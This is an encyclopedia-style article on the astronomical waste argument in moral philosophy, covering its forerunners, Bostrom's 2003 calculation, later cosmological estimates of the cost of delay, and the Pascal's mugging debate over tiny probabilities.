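# The astronomical waste argument and the idea of astronomical stakes

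## Ideas and forerunners before 2003

The astronomical waste argument in moral philosophy concerns the value of the distant future and what people alive today should do about it. Bostrom (2003) named it and gave it its standard form in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that the stars within reach could support so many worthwhile lives that every year of delay in settling them loses an enormous amount of value, and that a catastrophe that permanently prevented settlement would lose far more. He concluded that a utilitarian should work to prevent such a catastrophe before doing anything else, including speeding up technology.

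Most parts of the astronomical waste argument existed before Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, combined them in a new way. Utilitarians had long disagreed about the value of people who may never exist, and several writers had tried to count the lives that a catastrophe would prevent.

### How to weigh lives that have not begun

The argument compares actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue service can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A will certainly save 10 people. Plan B has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of plan B is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, twice that of plan A. A plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving two million people would have the same expected value as plan B. Much of the later debate over astronomical waste concerns how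 far anyone should follow this arithmetic as the possible gain grows and its probability shrinks.

The sum also depends on the assumption that 2,000 lives are worth 200 times as much as 10. Bostrom calls a theory of value "aggregative" if it gives one person's welfare no less weight because many other happy people exist. Someone who values diversity, for example, may reject this and think that the trillionth happy life adds less than the first because it resembles so many others.

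Time-discounting raises a similar problem. Economists usually reduce the weight of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. At 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life lived today, and the entire future of a population of constant size, however long, counts for no more than about a hundred years of the present. At such a rate, an argument about billions of years loses most of its force. Bostrom's calculation uses no discounting. He says utilitarians commonly reject it for moral goods, though he thinks his conclusion could still hold with some discounting.

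According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so an extra happy life makes the world better, much as adding a happy year to an existing life does. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, asks whether public-health statisticians, who count the years of good life that people lose by dying early, should also count the years lost by never existing. A total utilitarian has reason to count both. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create a happy person is not a morally relevant loss.

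Person-affecting and total utilitarians would judge the same extinction very differently. Bostrom estimated that if humanity had died out suddenly in 2003, about six billion people would have lost some 40 years each, or 240 billion years of life in total. For a person-affecting utilitarian, this is nearly the whole loss (leaving aside the chance that people already alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement), and Bostrom places it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. A total utilitarian counts those years and also every life that would have followed.

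The people who "will exist anyway" mostly do not include our distant descendants, so a person-affecting view excludes far more of the future than its wording suggests. As Bostrom points out, different courses of action typically lead to different sperm fertilising different eggs, and so to different sets of future people, none of whom is better or worse off for the choice. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

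### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom wants to prevent more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To reach this definition, he sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are both global and, in his word, "terminal". For a single person, a terminal outcome might be death, but Bostrom also lists permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence, which the victim survives.

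His four kinds of existential disaster support this. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches posthumanity, Bostrom's term for a condition in which technology has taken people far beyond present human capacities. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one in which the things we value slowly and irreversibly fade. In his example of a whimper, minds can copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spend resources on play or other unproductive pursuits may be outcompeted by those that do not, until the pursuits disappear, and possibly consciousness with them.

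This broad definition makes some philosophical assumptions. Bostrom counts a permanent halt in technology as an existential disaster, which he calls a crunch, even if people go on living under it. People who see no special value in a posthuman future will find it odd to put that outcome in the same category as the death of everyone. The definition of a bang also assumes, as Bostrom admits, that it is not worse to be alive. Antinatalists deny something close to this. As Roberts (2025) describes their view in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, they think extinction is better than survival even if the future people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

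*Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this literature, makes the opposite complaint, that the definition is too narrow. Its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, faults Bostrom for setting the bar needlessly high, so that planetary disasters with mass suffering fall into a lesser class whenever humanity could recover. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. That answers the charge of callousness, but he still ranks these disasters lower, and the ranking matters a great deal once someone uses it to decide where money and effort should go.

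The 2002 paper already contains much of the practical advice in the 2003 paper. It recommends Maxipok, the rule of thumb that moral action should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. It also proposes slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. It does not estimate how much would be lost through delay, in lives or otherwise.

### Earlier attempts to count the loss

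The astronomer Carl Sagan had done a similar calculation for nuclear war. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) discussed nuclear winter, the prospect that smoke and dust from a nuclear exchange would darken and chill the Earth so badly that human extinction became possible. Some commentators had remarked that the death of everyone was only about ten times as many deaths as the several hundred million already expected from a nuclear war. Sagan objected that they were counting only the people the war would kill. He assumed a constant population, a lifespan of about 100 years, and a future for humanity of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 generations of roughly five billion people, or some 500 trillion people yet to come. By this measure, Sagan wrote, the stakes were a million times greater in extinction than in a war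 that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

Sagan's figure comes to 50 quadrillion years of life, about 200,000 times the 240 billion that a person-affecting utilitarian would count. He also named other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives. He thought it wise to contemplate the worst especially when its probability is "not extremely small", so he had no need to multiply a vast number by a minute one. He also pictured humanity staying on Earth. His practical question was the size of the nuclear arsenals, for which he gave a rough danger threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, and he did not consider the loss from delaying technology.

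Philosophers also wrote about nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought its effects on future generations were perhaps the most important consideration missing from the slogan "better red than dead". The passage that later writers quote most comes at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit's 1984 book on ethics and personal identity. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth would remain habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation was only a few thousand years old, so if 1% survived, nearly all of human history might still be to come. He expected utilitarians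 to agree because of the lost happiness, and he expected the same of people who care little about sums of happiness but a great deal about science, art and moral progress.

Parfit gives no head count or probabilities, and he does not estimate how much value delay would lose. He was also not a plain total utilitarian. If only the quantity of happiness matters, a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than ten billion people who live extremely well, and Parfit refused to accept this "Repugnant Conclusion". He tried an obvious repair, which was to put a ceiling on the value that extra people can add within any given period, but he saw no plausible ceiling on the badness of wretched lives. Suppose an enormous population is far happier than ours, but one person in every ten billion has a life not worth living. If everyone lives in the same century, the value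 of the good lives reaches its ceiling while the badness of the wretched lives keeps adding up, so the outcome is very bad. If the same lives are spread out at ten billion per century, the outcome is very good. Parfit named this the "Absurd Conclusion" and could not believe it. His difficulty matters for astronomical waste because a ceiling on the value of extra people is about the simplest way to resist the argument, and this particular ceiling makes the worth of a life depend on how many others live in the same century.

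A dispute in physics introduced probabilities. Around 1999 some people worried that RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. One group of physicists inferred from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of this over the machine's ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million, and called the bound "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at catastrophe risk assessments*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent added that a bound is not an estimate and that the true risk might well be zero, but he asked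 whether the bound alone should reassure anyone.

Kent then looked for a better standard. British radiation rules set the highest tolerable yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Applying the same caution to all of humanity requires a catastrophe risk far below 10⁻¹⁵. That figure counts only people alive now. Kent saw no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown descendant, so he gave their lives equal weight. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives in the billion years or so that the Earth has left, ten million times the present population. The acceptable risk falls by the same factor, to well below 10⁻²².

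Kent knew this last step was the weakest. He asked of a loss of future lives, "a cost to whom?" His answer was the people who never exist and also us, and he conceded that this answer had its difficulties. In a test much like Parfit's, he asked whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. He allowed that readers who say no will probably find nothing convincing in his treatment of future lives.

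He also partly addressed the trade-off between progress and safety. He answered the objection that such strict limits would stop progress by saying that nobody had shown they would. In a later revision of the paper, he accepted that caution might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that an unforeseen discovery might save or enable many future lives, which would count against strict limits. But he had left the settlement of other planets out of his estimate to keep it conservative, and he never worked out how much would be lost through delay.

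Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, calculated the loss from delay in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). He started from new evidence that the universe is dominated by a cosmological constant, an energy belonging to empty space that makes the universe expand ever faster. Such a universe has a horizon beyond which no signal can ever pass, and a lowest temperature below which nothing cools without using energy. A civilisation can therefore have only a limited amount of conscious experience, and the stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. Ćirković took the light of the Local Supercluster, the great group of galaxies that includes our own, to be a trillion times the Sun's output. He calculated that, at the present temperature of space, this energy could support the processing of about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information per century. He supposed that a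 civilisation could capture a tenth of this, and divided by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being. By this estimate, each century of delay in starting colonisation loses about 5 × 10⁴⁶ potential lifetimes.

Bostrom cited the figure a year later but had little confidence in it, because no known technology comes close to using the lost energy in this way. He made lower estimates of his own. His description of the calculation is slightly unfair, because he wrote that Ćirković assumed all of the lost entropy would be put to use, when the calculation assumes a tenth. Correcting this makes little difference, since a factor of ten changes the length of a 47-digit number by only one digit.

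Ćirković concluded that humanity should hurry to colonise space, warning that an overly conservative approach might forfeit a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could ever have. He cited Bostrom's work on existential risk but left such risks out of his estimate, mentioning them only as a reason to think the figure too low. A civilisation that has not yet spread is more exposed to disaster, so delay also increases the risk. His paper is more a companion to *Astronomical Waste* than a forerunner of it. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced the two in June 2002 as the opening papers of an online symposium, and each author thanked the other for his help. Bostrom began from the same kind of loss but concluded, as neither Ćirković nor any of the earlier writers had, that its size is a reason to put safety before speed.

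## Bostrom's argument of 2003, step by step

Bostrom spends about half of the seven pages of *Astronomical Waste*, published in the journal *Utilitas*, on a case for developing technology faster, based on an estimate of how many potential lives are lost with each second that space settlement is delayed. He then overturns this case by considering the chance that humanity never settles space at all.

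### Counting the lives

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that Ćirković had also used. Bostrom takes it to contain roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. To count them all, he has to assume that people could settle the whole supercluster and that nobody else will have taken it first.

Bostrom takes the computing power of a single star to be 10⁴² operations per second. The figure comes from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", huge computers that run on the output of a star. It assumes a planet-sized mass of machinery for each star and advanced molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines with atomic precision. Nobody has that technology, but a star like the Sun gives out enough energy. Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, 10⁴² erasures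 a second would take 3 × 10²¹ watts, and the Sun gives out over 100,000 times as much.

The last input is the processing power of the human brain, which Bostrom puts at 10¹⁷ operations per second, the high end of the estimates he cites. He adds that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly would take little more computing power. This step also makes the philosophical assumption that the simulated people would have experiences that matter as much as anyone else's. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* (2023) states that, for this to hold, consciousness and whatever else matters morally about a brain must depend on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of.

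The rest is multiplication and division:

- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ people alive at any one time

If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second is 10³⁸ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹), or roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

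Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. He assumes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, a little more than the Earth does now, but offers no source for this number. The supercluster would then hold 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people, and dividing by the same 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds gives about 3 × 10¹³. On this count, over ten trillion lives are lost with each second of delay.

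The two results differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. This is reasonable up to a point, because even if a simulated life took a billion times more computing than he assumes, a century of delay would still mean 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Ships would need millions of years to cross the supercluster, but the travel time doesn't affect the loss from a delay. If they set out one second late, every later arrival is one second late, so the loss is one second of the full population's existence. This holds only if the settled region's history ends at the same time regardless of the delay, as it would if the stars burned out on a fixed date. If the whole history simply happened a second later, nothing would be lost.

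He also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because most people think present lives typically are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

### The case for hurrying

On these numbers, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ on the biological count, and Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match that. Economic growth would also do good, because it lets technology advance sooner.

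Bostrom thinks that many people who are not utilitarians should also regard the waste as an enormous loss. They may believe that a good life includes more than pleasure or satisfied desires, such as flourishing, close relationships, noble character, self-expression and the appreciation of beauty. The calculation gives the same result as long as these goods add up across people and do not lose value over time. He thinks the argument still works if only a significant part of the good keeps adding up, or if future goods are discounted somewhat.

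These steps support the claim that delay causes a very large loss in absolute terms. They do not yet establish that anyone should make speed a priority, because Bostrom has so far assumed that settlement will happen and has asked only when.

### Why risk outweighs delay

An existential catastrophe would prevent settlement or spoil it permanently. Bostrom compares this loss with the loss from delay by their timescales. Galaxies last billions of years, while the delays anyone can realistically affect last years or decades. He gives no formula, but his example implies one.

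Suppose a settled region produces value at a steady rate for T years. Starting d years late loses d of those years, or d/T of the total value. A catastrophe before settlement loses nearly all of it, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by Δp adds about Δp of the total in expectation. A delay that makes the world safer is therefore worth accepting whenever Δp is greater than d/T. If T is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, the break-even delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. Bostrom writes that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

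Counting in lives gives the same answer. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so at 10³⁸ lives a century the whole future holds 10⁴⁵ lives, and one per cent of that is 10⁴³. A delay of 10 million years is 10⁵ centuries, which also loses 10⁴³ lives. On the biological estimate, both figures are 10²⁸. The paper's opening calculation of lives therefore does not affect the comparison between safety and speed. It matters when either of these is compared with anything else a philanthropist might do, such as curing a disease.

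The rule understates the case for safety a little, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 51%. Expected value then rises as long as the delay uses up less than 1/51 of the total time available, which is nearly 20 million years. The simple figure of 10 million years is right only when survival is already almost certain.

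Discounting weakens the argument here more than it weakened the claim about waste. At a discount rate of 1% a year, T is effectively only about 100 years, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth one year of delay. Safety might still matter more than speed, but no longer by a factor of millions.

The whole argument can stand as a list:

1. An action is better the greater the expected sum of wellbeing that results from it.
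2. A life counts for the same amount whenever it happens and however many other lives there are.
3. If Earth-originating civilisation settles the region within its reach, the region will support an astronomical number of worthwhile lives, at a roughly steady rate, for a period T of at least a billion years.
4. A delay of d years therefore loses about d/T of that value.
5. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it, so lowering the risk by Δp gains about Δp.
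6. People today can change the date of settlement by decades at most, which makes d/T smaller than one in ten million.
7. People today can change the risk by more than that.
8. The value in premise 3 is so large that no other use of their effort comes close in expected value.
9. So they should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including faster technology.

Bostrom supports premise 7 the least. He never estimates how much anyone can lower the risk. He writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement, this will outweigh their effect on its date. Taken literally, that is too strong. With T at a billion years, a cut in risk of one in a trillion is worth a delay of about nine hours, and some people's work may well shift technological progress by more than nine hours but change the risk by less than one in a trillion.

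Bostrom needs to compare reducing risk with speeding up settlement at equal effort. One person's effect on the date of settlement is probably tiny too, and somebody who could bring it forward by one second would do as much good by lowering the risk by 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper shows how much added safety is worth a given gain in speed, but not how much of either a given sum of money or a given career would produce.

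Bostrom's full conclusion applies only to "standard utilitarians", a narrower group than the list of sympathetic views might suggest. For them, reducing existential risk is priority "number one, two, three and four", and the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!", a close relative of Maxipok. For person-affecting utilitarians, speed also matters in its own right, because the survival of people now alive may depend on it. Bostrom is not quite consistent about mixed views, which add other principles to utilitarian ones. In the abstract he says that some of them will be committed to a similar bottom line, but in the last sentence of the paper he says only that they "might or might not" be, depending on what the mixture contains. The second statement is safer, because a duty to keep promises or to help the needy nearby could rule out an action however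 many future lives it would save.

He also sets aside two complications in footnotes. One is that our actions might affect infinitely many people. If two actions both have infinite expected value, premise 1 cannot rank them. He grants that utilitarians may have to compromise on their refusal to discount because of this possibility.

The other complication is that a civilisation from elsewhere may settle the galaxies before we arrive. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that this will not happen, and he treats the supercluster as big enough to make his point. The *Bayesian Investor Blog* (2007) raised this weakness in a post that otherwise praised the paper. It argued that Bostrom's conclusion fails if intelligent life very probably occupies most of the universe already, though its author had found no plausible argument for a probability that high.

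A total utilitarian has no reason to prefer human lives to equally happy alien ones, so our extinction would waste little if aliens would use the same galaxies as well as we would. But the probability of such aliens would have to be very high to undermine the argument. Even a probability of 99% only divides the expected loss by a hundred, from 10⁴⁵ lives to 10⁴³. The possibility also reduces the expected loss from delay in much the same way, since a galaxy that we reach too late would not stay empty. It therefore threatens the ranking of existential risk above other causes more than the ranking of safety above speed.

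### How much a year of delay costs

The figure of a billion years was a round number taken from the lifespan of galaxies, and later writers tried to improve on it. Paul Christiano (2013), in a blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the universe loses no more than about one part in ten billion of its potential each year. His reasoning, as the Effective Altruism Forum reports it, starts from the age of the universe, which is over ten billion years. If cosmic processes destroyed its potential much faster than that rate, little would be left by now, so we should not expect such a rate before looking at the evidence. The stars also seem to be burning down, and space expanding, slowly enough to fit the bound. An argument from the age of the universe cannot rule out a process that has only just begun, but it is a useful check on estimates that come from telescopes.

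The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord supplied an estimate of that kind. The expansion of space carries whole galaxies out of our reach every year. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) thought that this did not call for "a desperate rush", though he acknowledged that it might seem to. He reasoned that what matters is the share of our potential that we lose, which is only about one part in five billion a year.

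*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a later paper, gives the physics behind the number. It calls the region we could still influence the "affectable universe". This region is a sphere around the Earth, bounded by the horizon that no signal can cross, with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are today. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one in 5.5 billion. It contains some 20 billion galaxies, so about three of them move permanently out of reach each year.

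Ord estimates that this region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many as the supercluster on which Bostrom based his calculations. A civilisation whose ships were slower than light could reach only part of the region, and at a tenth of the speed of light it could reach only a thousandth of the matter. However, the proportion lost through delay stays much the same at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

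If we waited a million years, we would lose one in 5,000 of the galaxies we can now reach. We would lose 1% after 50 million years, about 20% after a billion, and about 80% after ten billion. In roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe would cut our own group of 55 galaxies off from everything else. The three estimates of the yearly loss compare as follows.

| Estimate | Share lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
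|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, taking T as a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Ord | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Christiano | at most about 1 in 10 billion | about 100 million years or more |

Bostrom's comparison was therefore cautious by a factor of five or ten. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching launch day by one part in five billion, or if it improves what civilisation would achieve in each galaxy by the same proportion. Because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, making the ships faster by one part in 15 billion would also be enough.

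The burning of the stars, with which Bostrom opened his paper, is a small part of the waste. According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while a civilisation that dropped matter into black holes could turn 5.7% of it into light. The starlight lost before we arrive hardly matters if anything like that is feasible. It matters more if starlight is all that anyone can ever use, although the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

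These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density for ever. Ord reports that observations fit this to within about 10% but do not settle it. If the density grew over time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms in a "Big Rip", and a civilisation might have much less time. If the acceleration faded away, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach, and the case for haste would be even weaker.

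The formula d/T treats the date when civilisation ends as fixed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the closely related question of what would happen if a burst of progress put every field a year ahead of where it would have been. If physics sets the end date, civilisation gains an extra year at its most advanced level. But a civilisation may instead bring about its own end, some fixed time after it acquires the means. Then a year of faster progress brings the end a year closer, and a year of delay loses nothing because it postpones the end by a year. As far as the end date is concerned, d/T is therefore the upper limit on the loss from delay.

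Delay can still be very harmful if it prolongs exposure to existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the argument compares two losses over a single decade. At Christiano's rate, failing to use the universe's resources loses about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years carries an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. A pause that merely left such a risk in place would therefore be very harmful because of the risk, not because of receding galaxies. Ćirković had counted this exposure as a reason to hurry. The Forum's page draws the opposite conclusion, because most existential risk comes from new technologies and speeding them up changes the risk. Both arguments are about safety, and Bostrom's comparison gives a reason to judge a proposed delay by its effect on total risk and ignore the waste,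 but it does not determine whether the delay would raise or lower that risk.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Some research suggests that delay might even increase what a civilisation can do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, tried to explain why we see no sign of aliens. They proposed that older civilisations may have taken what they need and gone dormant until the universe cools. Sleeping through a hot season in this way is called aestivation. In 2002, Ćirković had instead wanted humanity to hurry.

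Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant of nature and T is here the temperature of the surroundings. The minimum energy therefore falls in proportion to the temperature. Computers can avoid much erasure by running reversibly, but they must erase bits to correct errors, which are certain to occur over long periods. The coldest place to put the waste heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space. It is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools exponentially as space expands, until it reaches a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule used then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could therefore power more computation than the mass of the entire observable universe could today.

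Sandberg and colleagues did not expect any civilisation to achieve the full gain. A civilisation the size of a supercluster, working near the lowest temperature, would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to disperse. They thought a working temperature of 10⁻⁸ degrees more realistic, since below it quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The cosmic background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. The gain at that point is a factor of nearly 300 million, which is large but much smaller than the full gain.

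They concluded that all this makes the astronomical waste argument stronger, because the future at risk is so much larger. That conclusion follows for the total at stake, but the same reasoning undercuts the idea that every idle second is a loss, since energy saved for later would do far more. However, their civilisation first spreads out to secure its raw materials, and a galaxy that has drifted out of reach is no more useful in the cold future than it is now. Losing one galaxy in five billion still loses one part in five billion of the final total. Delay in using resources does little harm, and may even help, once somebody has secured them. Bostrom's figure for lives lost per second combines that kind of delay with delay in securing the resources.

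In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) objected to this physics, arguing that the relevant quantity is negentropy, not temperature. Negentropy is the gap between how disordered a physical system is and how disordered it could be. A computer uses it up when it erases errors, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Waiting is an advantage only if the waste disorder has to go into the background radiation, which is not the case today.

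They illustrate this with two bodies at different temperatures. An engine between them can draw power from the flow of heat, use it to clear a computer's memory, and push the resulting disorder into the colder body. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. Nothing passes into the background radiation, so its temperature doesn't matter and the civilisation loses no later bonus by acting now. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and the cold space around them.

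Bennett and colleagues agree that a civilisation gains by waiting in one situation, when it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between its own matter and the cooling sky, so it does best to wait for the lowest temperature. Even then, it could delay the wait by walling off portions of the background radiation and using each as a fresh reservoir, as long as it had matter left to build the walls.

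The comment seems to have the stronger argument. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that ordered systems other than stores of energy could be used for erasure, but set them aside because making one takes work unless it already exists in nature. Their critics reply that a great many do. The critics also checked their summary of the argument with Sandberg, who confirmed that it was fair. They are more tentative about the far future, where they allow that their simple model of the background radiation may fail, and the original argument with it.

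The factor of 10³⁰ is therefore a poor basis for estimating what is at stake. If the comment is right, the cooling sky also adds a reason to gather matter early, including matter that has already gone cold, because whoever holds it can wait longer before having to release waste heat into space. This restores only a little urgency to settlement, since it does not change how fast the galaxies recede. A year's delay would still lose about as much as adding a one-in-five-billion chance of catastrophe.

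## The first dispute over tiny probabilities, 2007 to 2014

Bostrom ranks existential risk above every other cause because of the size of the future, and this ranking seems to hold however small the chance of helping. If the future could hold 10⁴⁵ lives, an action with a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving it is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, over a hundred thousand times the number of people now alive. Some of the earliest doubts about this kind of multiplication came from people who agreed with Bostrom about existential risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI and was renamed MIRI in 2013.

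### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. One arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

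Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It halves the prior probability of a hypothesis (its probability before any evidence) for every extra bit that a computer program needs to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. That penalty is severe by everyday standards, but a short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger can raise the stakes enormously with almost no reduction in probability.

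In Pascal's original wager, an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about God. A common reply is that other possible gods offer infinite rewards for the opposite behaviour, so the rewards cancel out. Finite payoffs need not cancel exactly, and any remaining difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would be enough to determine the choice. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution and worried that an AI built to follow the arithmetic would pay.

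Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at about 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that so large a repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name his final offer:

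- Pascal gives up 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him.
- The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days.
- The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days.
- After subtracting the day he gives up, Pascal is 99 happy days ahead.

Pascal has already said that he sets no upper limit on value, does not discount the future and is not averse to risk, so he has no objection left and hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was naming a single probability for promises of every size. His first instinct was that larger promises are less credible, and this would have protected him if he had lowered the probability at least as fast as the promise grew.

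Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real problem. He was willing to put the chance that a random stranger had such powers below one in 10¹⁸, which is low enough to justify refusing the offer. Even a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives might not be enough, because the mugger's story could easily take more than 332 bits to specify, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But nobody can plausibly claim that the story takes 10¹⁰⁰ bits, as it would have to for its improbability to offset a promise of a googolplex lives (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). With numbers that large, increasingly outlandish hypotheses add ever larger amounts to the expected value, so the sum doesn't converge.

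Yudkowsky had coined the term for that failure, and he came to regret it because people applied the term to any charitable appeal with high stakes. The 10⁴⁵ lives in Bostrom's 2003 estimate correspond to only about 150 bits. They don't make the sum diverge, but anyone who multiplies them by a very small probability still has to explain where that probability came from.

### A penalty for leverage

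In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to make the probability fall fast enough. He suggested that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others. In his version of the idea, Yudkowsky assumed that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event, and that at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. A person picked at random then has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people.

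Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Before any evidence comes in, a promise to save N lives is worth at most N × 100/N = 100 lives in expectation, however large N is. If the mugger then produces evidence that is a million times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, the offer becomes a million times more valuable, whether he promises a googol lives or a googolplex.

Yudkowsky feared that this would make people unable to learn. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky and appears there at a keyboard, but his victim still refuses to pay, because the victim started with a probability of one in a googolplex and no human could take in enough evidence to overcome that. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that fit everything known about dark energy. The victim rejects them too, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people,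 which would give those alive today more influence than the victim can believe.

At the scale of the astronomical waste argument, the penalty is large, but evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depended on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. He put the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. With Bostrom's 10⁴⁵ lives, the same method gives 10⁻³³, or 110 bits. Yudkowsky pointed out that our eyes send the brain far more than that, about a megabit every second.

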